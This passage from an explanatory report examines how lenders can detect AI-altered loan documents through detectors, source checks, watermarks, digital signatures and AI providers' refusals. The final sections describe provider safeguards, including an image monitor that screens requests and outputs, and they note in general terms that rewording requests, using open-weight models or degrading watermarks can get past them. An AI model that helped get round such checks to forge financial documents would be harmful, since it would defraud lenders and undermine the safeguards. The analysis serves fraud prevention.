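| Genuine files flagged | 475 | 495 |
| Share of flagged files that are genuine | 62% | 89% |

In the second case, a lender that rejected every flagged file would turn down about eight genuine ones for each forgery it stopped. This ratio depends heavily on the rate of fraud, which lenders don't know precisely.

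Passing the check reduces the chance that a file is false by a little over half. If 5 percent of all files are false, about 2.2 percent of those that pass are false. If 1 percent are false, the figure is about 0.4 percent.

The false-alarm rate can be much higher per applicant than per file, so a rate that sounds small for one file may be intolerable for an application. Joan sends six financial documents: an electricity bill, two pay stubs and three bank statements. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one will be flagged is about 26 percent. The true figure could be lower because the errors probably aren't independent. A detector that wrongly flags one photo from her phone may well flag the others.

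The lender can raise the threshold for flagging a document, which reduces false alarms but lets more forgeries through. The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged file. The lender can tolerate many false alarms if a flag leads only to a quick question or a second check, but a false alarm rate of even 1 percent may be too high if it leads to an automatic refusal.

Honest applicants suffer much of the harm from these mistakes. The lender pays for staff time and may lose a good customer, but Joan could wait several days for money to replace the car she uses to get to work. If the lender refuses her without explaining that software flagged her pay stub, she has no chance to correct the error. A refusal may also do more harm to someone with few other lenders to choose from.

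False alarms are unlikely to fall evenly on applicants. Someone who downloads a statement from a major bank may be less likely to be wrongly flagged than someone who photographs a paper document in poor light, works for a small employer with an unusual payslip or edits a PDF to hide an unrelated account number. The studies described here don't measure false alarms by type of applicant, so a lender would have to check its own records.

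Staff who review flagged files may not be able to correct the software's mistakes, because they are poor at recognising AI edits by eye. If two account numbers don't match, the reviewer can ask the applicant about the difference. A score of 0.83 from a pixel detector gives the reviewer nothing specific to ask about unless the software can also show which part of the page caused it, and even the better detectors often locate edits badly.

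## Can lenders check the facts at the source?

Lenders can check many of the facts in an applicant's documents directly with the bank, employer or public body that holds the records. This is called source verification. If a lender can see the account that receives an applicant's wages, a forged bank statement won't help the applicant, however good it looks. But these checks work only for applicants who have suitable records and agree to share them, and accurate records can still give a false picture of someone's income.

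### Where the source got the fact

| Check | Who supplies the fact | What the supplier can report |
|---|---|---|
| Bank data | The applicant's bank | Payments into and out of the account, and usually the holder's name |
| Payroll data | The employer or its payroll company | Pay, employer and dates of employment |
| Tax records | The tax authority | Income that the taxpayer and employers reported, usually for past years |
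| Name-and-number match | The government body that issued the number | Whether a name, number and birth date belong together |
| Address record | A credit bureau | Addresses that lenders have reported for the applicant |
| Phone call | The employer | Whether the applicant works there, and sometimes the salary |

Some of these sources may only be repeating what the applicant once told them. Joan's employer knows her salary because it pays her, but a credit bureau has her address mostly because she gave it to other lenders, so the bureau's record is much weaker evidence.

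### Bank and payroll data

In open banking, a customer authorises a bank to share account data with another firm. Joan would typically choose her bank from a list on the lender's website, log in and agree to share. An aggregator, a company that connects banks with firms that want customer data, then passes her transactions to the lender. In an older method called screen scraping, the customer gives her password, and software logs in as her and copies the data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025), direct connections are most common at larger banks because smaller banks find them relatively expensive to build.

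Bank data shows that certain payments reached the account. It usually includes the account holder's name, so an applicant couldn't pass off a better-paid colleague's statements as their own by changing the name. It doesn't show whether a deposit was wages, so the lender's software has to infer that from the payer, the amount and the timing.

The Congressional Research Service reports that at least 100 million American consumers had authorised a firm to see their financial data by 2024, including people who only wanted a budgeting app. The verification company Nova Credit says it reaches institutions covering 98 percent of US consumers, according to its announcement on the financial-technology news site Finextra, *Nova Credit introduces document fraud detection kit*. But an applicant with an account at one of those institutions may still forget her password or refuse to connect the account.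 The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* describes technical barriers and a lack of common standards as continuing obstacles to widespread use.

Payroll data shows income more directly. Equifax, the credit bureau, runs the best-known American payroll database, The Work Number, using records from employers and payroll companies. Other services ask the applicant to log in to her payroll account and share its data. Lenders negotiate prices with the supplier, and American mortgage lenders have long complained about what they pay. Whether Joan's dental practice is in such a database probably depends on whether it uses a large payroll company. People without an employer won't be in one.

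### Tax records and Social Security numbers

American lenders can get a borrower's income records from the tax authority, the IRS, for $4 a transcript. The borrower has to authorise each request. If she does so through her online account, the transcript arrives within hours, while the older fax method takes two or three business days. The transcript shows what she or her employer reported to the IRS, so altering a pay stub doesn't change it. But it is a poor guide to her current pay if she has just changed jobs or had a raise. And if she downloads the transcript and emails it to the lender herself, she could have altered it first.

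The Social Security Administration offers a cheaper check on identity. The lender sends an applicant's name, Social Security number and date of birth, and gets back a yes or no, along with which detail doesn't match and whether the agency has a record of the person's death. The agency's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* lists an annual fee of $5,100 for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each if the lender uses them all. The largest plan costs about $5.9 million a year for up to 200 million checks, or about 3 cents each. Small lenders can go through a service provider instead of enrolling themselves. The applicant has to consent in writing but can sign electronically.

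This check could expose a synthetic identity that combines a real number with a made-up name. It would not catch a thief who has all of Joan's correct details, or detect Joan's inflated salary. It may be most useful for people with little credit history. Socure, which sells identity checks, says in its *eCBSV FAQs* that the check often increases coverage by 5 percent for applicants aged 18 to 21, and by more than 12 percent in some groups with thin credit files.

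Lenders appear to use the number check far more than tax records. The Social Security Administration based its fees on 21 enrolled organisations making 68 million checks a year in total, according to its *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025). In its *2025 Supporting Statement 1545-1872* (2025), the IRS expected only about 5.3 million requests a year on the form that lenders use. The comparison is rough, since lenders have other ways to check income and can use the number check for more than loans. Convenience may also explain part of the gap. The IRS estimates that its form takes an applicant 55 minutes, and someone who could get a loan elsewhere in ten may not want to spend that long.

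### Addresses and phone calls

Joan's credit report includes her recorded addresses, so a lender that orders it gets them at little or no extra cost. If the address on her application differs substantially from the one in her file, American law requires the bureau to tell the lender. This notice helps against a thief who wants the bank's letters sent elsewhere, but it also flags honest people who have just moved, and it covers only people with a credit file. A lender could instead post a code to the address and ask Joan to enter it online. This shows only that she has access to post sent there, though an electricity bill shows little more.

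Calling the employer is the oldest of these checks and needs no database. The lender has to find the number independently, because a forger can print an accomplice's number on a pay stub. Fannie Mae, a company that buys many American mortgages, has long required lenders to find the number themselves when they confirm a borrower's job by phone. Calling should work well for Joan, since the dental practice has a listed number that its patients use. The call takes perhaps ten minutes of staff time if somebody answers. Many employers will confirm a job but not a salary, and some applicants would rather their boss didn't know they were borrowing.

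### What a source check is worth

The price of a check matters a good deal for small loans. The invented bank from earlier makes 10,000 loans of $9,000 and loses $72,000 to false pay stubs. A $4 tax transcript for every borrower would cost $40,000, so the bank would have to prevent about 56 percent of those losses to break even, before counting staff time or customers who give up. If it ordered transcripts only for the 1,000 applications that looked riskiest, it would spend $4,000, and preventing one $6,000 loss would more than cover that.

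An article in National Mortgage Professional, by the founder of a company that detects false documents, recommends roughly this approach for mortgages. Lenders would use automated checks for routine files and directly verify files with several independent warning signs. But a person or software must first notice those signs, so a lender might never check a good forgery with the source. If the lender also verified some files at random, it could catch some of these forgeries and estimate how many it had been missing.

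Documents remain common even where lenders have alternatives. When it launched a tool to inspect documents, Nova Credit said its clients' reliance on them had fallen by 60 percent. The baseline is unclear, but the figure implies that a substantial share of the work still involves documents. The August 2026 National Mortgage Professional article says mortgage underwriting still depended heavily on documents, though its author, like Nova Credit, sells document checks.

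A fall in the number of uploads also doesn't show how much fraud or default a source check prevents. Jiang and colleagues found that mortgage borrowers who had to prove their income fell behind less often than those who only stated it. This is some indirect evidence that source checks may help, but those borrowers usually proved their income with documents. A lender could measure the effect of a source check by assigning it to applicants at random and comparing later defaults. Comparing applicants who share their data with those who refuse would be misleading, because people with something to hide are more likely to refuse.

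### What brokers and lenders have done

Two Australian aggregators, companies that connect brokers with lenders, responded quickly to the October survey on AI and home-loan documents. Both urged brokers to verify information at the source, Martin (2026) reports in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny*. Blake Buchanan of Specialist Finance Group said clients could no longer just drop off a payslip, and that accepting one would not protect a broker from an accusation of complicity. Christa Malkin of Australian Finance Group warned brokers not to assume that lenders' technology would catch everything.

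The two main broker associations followed in November. They advised brokers to pause a suspicious application, keep the original documents, record the concern and refer it to compliance staff while seeking independent verification, according to *Broker bodies spell out what to do when loan documents look altered* (Martin, 2026). Both associations support digital checks with the client's consent. The Mortgage & Finance Association of Australia also wants access to income data from the tax office. The Finance Brokers Association of Australia said such tools should complement brokers' judgment, not replace it.

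The associations have some interest in where the blame falls. The chief executive of the finance brokers' group said brokers "should not be expected to carry the burden alone". Brokers arrange 81.6 percent of new Australian home lending, and a dishonest broker can alter a client's documents before the lender sees them. Sending the data straight from the bank to the lender would also prevent this, though the associations have less reason to mention that problem.

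These recommendations don't show how many brokers have changed what they do. The American evidence is also anecdotal. In *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns*, Sexton (2026) reports that Peter Idziak, a mortgage attorney, described his side of the business as "much more verification" than before, including checks on employment and bank statements. An executive at Ocrolus, which sells document analysis to mortgage lenders, told the same publication that finding a bad file late is expensive because the lender has already paid to process it. That is a reason to contact the source early, at least when the check is cheap.

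### Who may see the bank data

American lenders can't yet count on a stable legal right to bank data, even with the customer's consent. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts, and the CFPB issued a rule to implement it in October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule requires banks with at least $850 million in assets, and some other firms, to share 24 months of transactions, free of charge, with firms the customer authorises. A bank and two banking groups sued the day it was issued.

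The largest institutions would have had to comply with the CFPB's open banking rule by 30 June 2026, but a federal judge in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing it before then, American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* reports. The rule has not been repealed, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that state officials might argue they can enforce it. The CFPB has been rewriting the rule, and its notice, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, lists four issues: who may act for a consumer, who pays, data security and privacy. By August, the bureau had sent a new proposal to the White House for review, but its contents were still secret, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026).

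The most heated argument is about fees. In 2025, JPMorgan Chase told aggregators that it would start charging them, citing the cost of maintaining secure connections. Financial-technology firms replied that such charges are illegal and would harm competition. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that JPMorgan has since reached deals with Plaid, the largest aggregator, and similar companies. The Plaid deal includes a pricing structure, but the companies did not publish it.

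In June 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the CFPB intended to let banks charge fees after a certain number of free requests. The fees might barely affect Joan's lender, which needs to look at her account once, whereas a budgeting app may check it every day. But that depends on whether the free requests are counted per customer or per firm. For now, most sharing takes place under private contracts, at prices that banks and aggregators negotiate, so it can continue without the rule.

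Other countries have clearer rules. British payment law requires banks to let authorised firms see a customer's payment account if the customer consents, and banks can't require those firms to sign a contract first. Australia's Consumer Data Right requires banks to share data with accredited firms, and customers can also have it sent to a mortgage broker. The right doesn't cover tax-office income records, which may be why the brokers' association asks for those separately.

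India licenses companies called account aggregators to carry financial data from one institution to another. They pass on encrypted data that they can't read, under the customer's consent, which specifies the purpose and duration. Banks can choose whether to join, but any bank that receives data through the system must also supply it.

A right of access may go unused, and most of these schemes still require the applicant to complete several steps on a phone.

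### Real records that mislead

Source checks are good at exposing false copies, but some frauds put false information into the source itself. Malkin gives the example of salary staging, in which real transfers imitate wages. The bank reports the deposits correctly, and it may take careful questioning to discover that they aren't wages. Malkin warns that digital data can show that the figures are genuine and still be incomplete.

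Payroll data has a similar weakness. Buchanan says some would-be fraudsters pay for payroll subscriptions to produce "legitimate" payslips. Because these payslips come from a real payroll system, they would also pass a check of the PDF's structure. A fraudster can also set up a shell employer, a company that exists on paper mainly to vouch for invented jobs, and have an accomplice answer the lender's calls. Looking up the employer's number independently gives the lender little protection when the fraudster also controls the company's website and directory listing.

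Comparing sources helps because a scheme usually leaves a gap in at least one of them. Buchanan says that comparing payslips with bank statements and tax-office records exposes those from bogus payroll accounts. Staged wages may have no matching payroll or tax record. A shell employer could make all three sources agree by reporting the wages and paying tax on them, but that costs money and leaves a trail. An organised group seeking several mortgages might think it worthwhile, but Joan almost certainly wouldn't for $9,000.

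Even a check that a determined fraudster can defeat may therefore prevent a lot of first-party fraud. Joan could alter a pay stub in a couple of minutes on the evening she applies, but she would have to plan weeks ahead to stage wages, and find spare money and someone to help.

Source checks do less against people who use somebody else's account. A thief with Joan's bank password could connect her account to a loan application, and the lender would see her real name and wages. The thief would find it harder to profit if the lender paid the loan only into Joan's account. That would not help if the thief could move the money out, or if the account belonged to a mule, a person who lets criminals use an account in their name. Lemonnier also found accounts for sale that had already passed identity checks.

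A fraudster can also give consent while posing as the customer. Many services confirm consent with a code sent to the customer's phone, and the Indian gang described earlier allegedly began by changing the phone numbers on its victims' identity records.

### Applicants without the right records

Source checks are least useful for people whose income or history doesn't appear in the usual databases. Shah (2026), in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking*, argues that current systems exclude people who don't bank online, because the systems identify customers by username and password, and that the technology to include these people already exists. Forty million would be about 15 percent of American adults. The number comes from an opinion article, but it is compatible with Nova Credit's 98 percent, because someone can have an account at a connected bank and never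 have set up a password.

People paid in cash may have no electronic record of much of their pay. If they deposit it, the bank can confirm the deposit but not where the money came from. Recent migrants may have a good salary and a local bank account but no domestic tax return or credit file yet, and their statements from their previous country will probably arrive as PDFs.

Self-employed people have plenty of records, but these can be hard to interpret. Money coming into a plumber's account has to pay for pipes and a van before any of it is income. A tax return shows the profit, but only for a past year and after deductions that may make the business look poorer than it is. Malkin thinks tax-office data would be particularly useful for these borrowers, and it is certainly better than a profit-and-loss statement that anybody could type. The group is large. Nova Credit's announcement says 58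 million people have income from independent work, which it calls 36 percent of Americans, though it must mean 36 percent of workers.

Other applicants have the records but don't want to share them. Two years of bank transactions can reveal a person's medical treatment, religion, donations and arguments with an ex-husband, which is a lot to disclose for a $9,000 loan. With screen scraping, the applicant also has to share her bank password. The 2024 American rule would limit firms to using data that is reasonably necessary for the product the customer asked for, but the CFPB can't currently enforce it. An applicant's consent also means less if she can't get the loan without sharing her data.

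A lender could stop accepting documents and take only applicants whose facts it can check at the source. The argument for this is that forgers will choose whichever check is easiest to pass. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants misstate their income, and 60 percent of honest applicants share their bank data but only 10 percent of the dishonest ones do. Of the 4,100 applicants who send documents instead, 180 are lying, or 4.4 percent. The rate among all applicants is 2 percent, so the lender has good reason to examine these files more carefully.

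But the other 3,920 are honest, and refusing all of them to stop 180 would be crude. It would probably hurt older people, migrants and casual workers most, and some would end up borrowing from more expensive lenders. It makes more sense to keep accepting documents but check the facts in them another way. Joan's lender could call the dental practice, ask for a tax transcript or have the employer send a letter directly. If an applicant is paid in cash, there may be nobody to call, so the lender might offer a smaller loan first and see whether she repays it.

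## Can watermarks and signatures show which documents are real?

Lenders could judge documents more easily if the files carried reliable provenance, which is evidence of where a file came from and how it was changed. AI companies can mark what their tools produce, and banks, employers and utilities can sign what they issue. Signatures are much better evidence, because a forger can choose a tool that leaves no mark but cannot produce a bank's signature. But most of the documents Joan would send are probably unsigned, even though the big AI companies have started marking their output.

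### How AI companies mark their output

One method is to attach a signed record, known as Content Credentials, to the file. The record's format is set by C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) explains that the record can show how someone created a file and what edits followed. A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, lists the company that signed the record, the image model and the time of creation to the second. If the record showed that OpenAI's model generated Joan's March bank statement in July, her lender probably wouldn't need an expert to tell that the statement was fake.

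But a C2PA record is easy to lose, even by accident. *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, notes that metadata can disappear when someone uploads a file to social media or converts it to another format. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the record, and neither does a printout.

A watermark is part of the image itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image's pixels in ways that people can't see but a matching detector can read. Google designed it to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*). A SynthID watermark carries less information than a C2PA record, so OpenAI puts both in its images.

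SynthID did very well in Google's own tests. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October 2025 paper in which DeepMind researchers altered watermarked images in various ways. Even under the worst alterations, the detector found 99.72 percent of the watermarks, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The next best method found 83.37 percent. The test used a version of SynthID for partner companies, so the public detector may perform differently.

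Deliberate attempts to remove a watermark may damage it more than ordinary alterations do. Researchers at the University of Waterloo showed in 2025 that one method could weaken many kinds of image watermark, even if the attacker didn't know how they worked. Printing a page and photographing the printout damages a watermark more than taking a screenshot does, because it adds the printer's dots, the camera's noise and a change of angle. Documents may also be harder to watermark than photographs, because blank paper has little texture in which to hide a pattern.

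### Who can check for the marks

In October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can check a file for SynthID. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Apple's models will follow "soon". Google makes Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI makes GPT-Image-2, the two image models that did best at reproducing text in the tests described earlier.

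The website is not much use to a lender with thousands of files. Rijo reports that the website accepts 11 image formats but not PDFs, limits how many files a person can check each day and bans automated bulk checks. Google's chatbot, Gemini, also checks for the mark, but only one file at a time, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

OpenAI's checker is more practical because it accepts PDFs as well as images, and organisations can connect it to their own software. But it looks only for marks associated with OpenAI's tools, so a lender would have to check each file with several companies. The lender would also be sending those companies its customers' bank statements, which would require a legal basis and probably a contract.

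A document can carry a watermark without being fraudulent. OpenAI describes a positive result as a sign that one of its tools likely "processed" the content, which includes many honest uses. For example, a loan applicant might photograph a crumpled pay stub and ask a chatbot to straighten and brighten the image. The result could carry a watermark even if every figure were correct. The sensible response is to ask the applicant for the original.

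### Why a missing mark means little

If a checker finds no mark, the file may still be AI-generated. According to OpenAI's guide, someone may have stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, or the image may come from an older model or another company's model.

A forger can also use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Fu and colleagues used one such model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to alter fields on electronic invoices. The developer may supply software that adds a watermark, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can use different software. Ordinary PDF editors and document templates leave no AI mark, and they probably still account for most forgeries.

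A detected watermark is much stronger evidence than a missing one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 files, of which 200 are false. AI tools that add watermarks produced 20 of the false files, and the detector finds all 20. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the 9,800 genuine files, or about 10. Two thirds of the 30 flagged files are therefore false, compared with 2 percent of all files, so a flagged file is well worth investigating. Among the unflagged files, 1.8 percent are false, so the lender has learned almost nothing about them.

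Google describes false detections as very rare, so the public detector's false-alarm rate may be below 0.1 percent. A valid C2PA record is stronger evidence than a watermark because it includes a signature, which cannot appear in a file by chance.

It would be a serious mistake for a lender to treat a missing watermark as a sign that a document is real. Loan staff who saw a green tick labelled "no AI detected" might examine the file less carefully, even though the 180 remaining false files in the example would all get that tick.

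### What the marking laws require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the images, audio, video and text it produces in a form that software can read. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, while systems already on the market had until 2 December (European Commission, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and for large companies the higher figure applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). On 10 June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can comply (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*).

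Companies must also give people a way to detect the marks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) envisages shared detection tools that work across companies and ideally run on the user's own device. Lenders would then not have to send statements to several AI firms. Until standards for such tools exist, companies may use their own.

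The guidelines, which aren't binding, exempt minor edits such as cropping and colour correction but not edits that change the meaning of the content. If Joan used an image model to change $2,600 to $4,100 on a photo of her pay stub, the edit would be small but would change the meaning, so the model's provider should presumably mark the image. The requirement is less clear if an AI agent changes the same figure in a native PDF, because the duty covers text but the guidelines exclude "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters".

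Anthropic set out in August how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*), and OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October (OpenAI, 2026, update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*). But a text watermark would probably not help with a pay stub. Text watermarks generally work by favouring some words over others in a way that a detector can recognise, so they need a passage that the model could have worded in many ways. A pay stub is mostly figures that the forger has already decided, which leaves little wording for the model to vary.

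The largest gap concerns open-weight models. The guidelines apply the marking duty to complete AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but not to an open-source model published on its own. The Commission only encourages developers of those models to build in marks. A forger who turns such a model into a working tool is unlikely to add a watermark to comply with the AI Act.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in early August 2026, alongside the European rules, according to Maxwell (2026), in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*. Where technically feasible, providers must embed a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create or alter. It must identify the provider, the system and the time, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Providers must also offer a free tool to check for it.

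The state has already widened the law through an amendment that took effect on 30 September, according to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The amendment removed an exemption for systems with a million monthly users or fewer, and the law now covers any provider whose system is publicly accessible in California, again with an exception for minor modifications such as cropping. But it does not cover text, so an agent that rewrites the characters in a PDF appears to fall outside it.

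### How a bank would sign a statement

A digital signature lets a lender check that a file came from a particular issuer and that nobody has changed it since. Suppose the bank that receives Joan's wages wants to sign her March statement.

The bank's software calculates a hash of the PDF, a short number that depends on everything in the file. If Joan changes a single digit, the hash will almost certainly be completely different. The software then combines the hash with the bank's private key, a number that only the bank holds, to produce the signature, and stores the signature in the PDF. Joan downloads the file and sends it to her lender.

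The lender's software calculates the hash of the file it received. It then uses the bank's public key, a number that anyone may know, to check whether the signature matches that hash. No one can use the public key to make a signature.

A small example shows how this works in RSA, a common signature method. The bank publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose the statement's hash is 2. The bank raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29, as the signature. The lender raises 29 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash. If Joan has changed a deposit and the hash is now 5, the check fails. Anyone could work out the secret number here by splitting 33 into 3 times 11. In place of 33, banks would use a number with more than 600 digits, which is impractical to split.

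The lender still has to know whose public key it is using, so the bank obtains a certificate, a file in which a trusted company or public body confirms that the key belongs to the bank. The lender's software checks that the certificate was signed by an issuer on its list of trusted issuers and that it was valid when the bank signed the document.

Lenders can easily forget to check that the name on the certificate is the name of the bank on the statement. Joan could get a certificate in her own name, forge a statement and sign it, and some PDF viewers would correctly show the signature as valid, even though it was hers and not the bank's.

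If all these checks pass, the lender can be confident that the figures are the ones the bank issued, which examining pixels or fonts cannot establish. Researchers have found ways to change what some signed PDFs display without triggering a warning, so lenders need to keep their checking software up to date.

A signature doesn't show that the person who sent the statement is the account holder. It also can't expose staged wages, because the bank would sign a record of those deposits like any others. The signature on a March statement remains valid after Joan loses her job in April, whereas a live connection to her account would show that her wages had stopped.

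### Documents that survive printing

Printing a PDF or taking a screenshot of it produces a copy without the signature. France has a partial solution called 2D-Doc, a square barcode that contains the main facts from a document and the issuer's signature of those facts. It appears on income-tax notices and on some energy and telephone bills, which French people commonly use as proof of address. The recipient scans the barcode, and software checks the signature and displays the signed name and address. The recipient then has to compare these with the printed page, since a forger could copy a real barcode onto a false bill.

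Another approach is to print a code that the recipient looks up with the issuer. Spanish public bodies put a secure verification code on many of their documents, and anyone who enters it on the official website can see the original. The lender doesn't need to use any cryptography. But the issuer has to keep the website and documents available, and the lender has to find the website without relying on the document, because a QR code on a forged document can lead to a forged website, just as the phone number on a fake pay stub can lead to an accomplice.

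A lookup code is a simple form of source verification. Unlike a live bank connection, it lets Joan choose one document to reveal without giving anyone access to her account.

| What Joan sends | C2PA record from an AI tool | Watermark from an AI tool | Issuer's PDF signature | Signed barcode or lookup code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A copy in another format | Often lost | Usually survives | Lost | Survives |
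| A screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Lost | Survives if legible |
| A photo of a printout | Lost | Uncertain | Lost | Survives if legible |

### Credentials on a phone

A verifiable credential replaces the document with individual facts, such as a name or a birth date, that the issuer has signed. The customer keeps them in a wallet app on a phone. A lender asks for the facts it needs, the customer approves the request, and the lender's software checks the issuer's signature.

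Joan doesn't have to reveal everything in the credential. In a common design, the issuer combines each fact with a random number, calculates a hash of the two and signs the list of hashes. Joan's phone sends the lender the signed list, but only the facts she wants to share and their random numbers. The lender recalculates the hashes for those facts and checks that they are on the list. The random numbers stop the lender from guessing the other facts, which would otherwise be easy for something like a birth date.

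The phone can also hold its own private key, which the issuer links to the credential. Someone who copied Joan's credential could not use it without her phone. A signed PDF lacks this protection, since anyone with a copy can send it.

Some American states issue driving licences in this form. Ohio has offered one for Apple's wallet app since 2024, so Joan could have one. Her lender would need software that accepts it online, but it would be much more reliable evidence of her name, birth date and address than a photo of a plastic card.

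The EU plans to make such wallets available to everyone. A 2024 law requires each member country to offer at least one by late December 2026, and banks will generally have to accept them about a year later from customers who choose to use them. The draft AMLA standard that makes electronic identity the first choice for remote customers would give lenders another reason to adopt the wallets.

The wallets should help with identity first, then address, and with income last if at all. The law lists the information in public records that governments must make available for verification, which includes address but not an individual's income. A bank or employer could issue a credential stating someone's pay, but the law doesn't require this.

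### Who issues signed documents now

Governments seem to have gone further than banks and employers. In India, people can download a signed PDF of their national identity record, called Aadhaar, which shows their name, birth date and address. More than a billion people have an Aadhaar number. The Reserve Bank of India's know-your-customer directions allow customers to submit electronic documents that carry the issuer's valid digital signature, including those from DigiLocker, a government service that stores official documents.

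The Netherlands has the most useful example for affordability checks. UWV, the agency that administers employee insurance, lets workers download a signed PDF that lists their employers and wages. Mortgage lenders use it to calculate an applicant's income. If a worker alters the file, the signature breaks. The figures come from employers' payroll reports, so a lender doesn't have to phone each employer.

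Some banks and payroll companies sign their PDFs too, but there seem to be no published figures for the share of loan applicants who have a signed bank statement or pay stub. A lender could find the share among its own applicants at little cost by using free software to look for signatures in the files it has already received.

### Why adoption is slow

The issuer bears the expense of signing documents, while other firms get most of the benefit. If Joan's bank signs her statements, it has to protect a private key, renew certificates and answer calls from customers confused by a message in their PDF viewer, but the benefit goes to the rival bank that is about to lend her $9,000. Payroll companies have even less reason to sign, since few employers choose a payroll service based on whether it helps their employees' lenders.

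Banks could end this deadlock by all agreeing to sign their statements, because most of them also lend and would receive signed statements in return. Small employers would get no similar benefit from signing income records. This may be why the best example of signed income records comes from a public agency, which can sign them for a whole country's workforce.

Lenders also can't require signed documents while most honest applicants have none. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants would misstate their income, and none of them can get a signed document to support the false figure. If the lender rejected everyone without a signed document, it would block all 200 false claims, but it would also turn away most of the 9,800 honest applicants.

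| Share of honest applicants with signed documents | Honest applicants rejected | Dishonest applicants rejected | Share of rejected applicants who are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7,840 | 200 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 200 | 3.9% |
| 90% | 980 | 200 | 17% |
| 99% | 98 | 200 | 67% |

Even if 90 percent of honest applicants had signed documents, a lender that rejected unsigned ones would turn away almost five honest applicants for each liar. It could do better by accepting signed documents quickly and checking unsigned ones at the source. At 90 percent, it would have to check 1,180 applications instead of 10,000.

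A lender doesn't have to wait for every issuer to sign its documents. If it knows that one large bank signs all its statements, it can refuse an unsigned file in that bank's name and ask the applicant to download the original. Forgers could respond by pretending to have an account at a bank that doesn't sign. But that is harder for someone like Joan, who wants to change one figure on her own statement. She would have to invent an account at another bank, with a history that fits the rest of her application.

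Once a bank signs everything it issues, a lender has reason to suspect an unsigned statement in that bank's name, even if no AI company marks its output. Wider adoption doesn't help watermarks in the same way. If 99 percent of image models left a permanent mark, a forger could use one of the others, so the lender would still learn little from finding no watermark.

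## Can refusals by AI models prevent the forgeries?

AI companies could prevent some forgeries by having their models refuse to make them. The largest providers all ban fraud and enforce the ban with trained refusals, filters and account suspensions. These controls probably deter some casual forgers, but they do much less against someone who rewords the request or tries another tool. There seems to be no published measurement of how much loan fraud they prevent.

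### What the providers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most specific rule. It bans creating, buying or selling falsified documents, including fake IDs and false financial or employment records. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, generally ban deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation but have no separate rule on false documents. OpenAI's commerce policies do exclude fake IDs and services that make or sell false documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also has a general ban on fraud, and Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

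Joan would break the rules of any of these companies if she used its models to raise the pay on her stub for a loan application. But OpenAI and Google mostly ban uses such as fraud, while Anthropic also bans making fake documents. A ban based on purpose is hard to apply because the model usually has to guess why the user wants the document. A fake receipt for a film set, for example, doesn't defraud anyone. When journalists asked OpenAI in 2025 why ChatGPT would produce fake receipts, a spokesperson suggested that they could help with "teaching people about financial literacy", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*. That is a real use, though not a very common one.

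### How providers enforce the rules

Providers train their models to refuse some requests, but don't rely on refusals alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes several checks on each image, any of which can block it. Suppose Joan uploads a photo of her pay stub and asks for a change. A language model first compares her request with OpenAI's policies. A second model, the monitor, then examines the photo and the request together for signs of a malicious edit. If the image model makes the edit, the monitor inspects the result before Joan sees it.

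Other controls apply to the user's account. Anthropic may warn users who break its rules, slow down their access, or suspend or ban them, and it forbids banned users from returning under another account. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page describes automated systems and human reviewers that look for misuse, including fraud. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model so that it can refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as high-risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

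Business Today (2026) reported in April that Anthropic has also begun asking for government identification and a live selfie from a small number of users whose activity looks fraudulent or abusive. Lenders use much the same check, and it has the same weakness here because a skilled forger may have a false licence.

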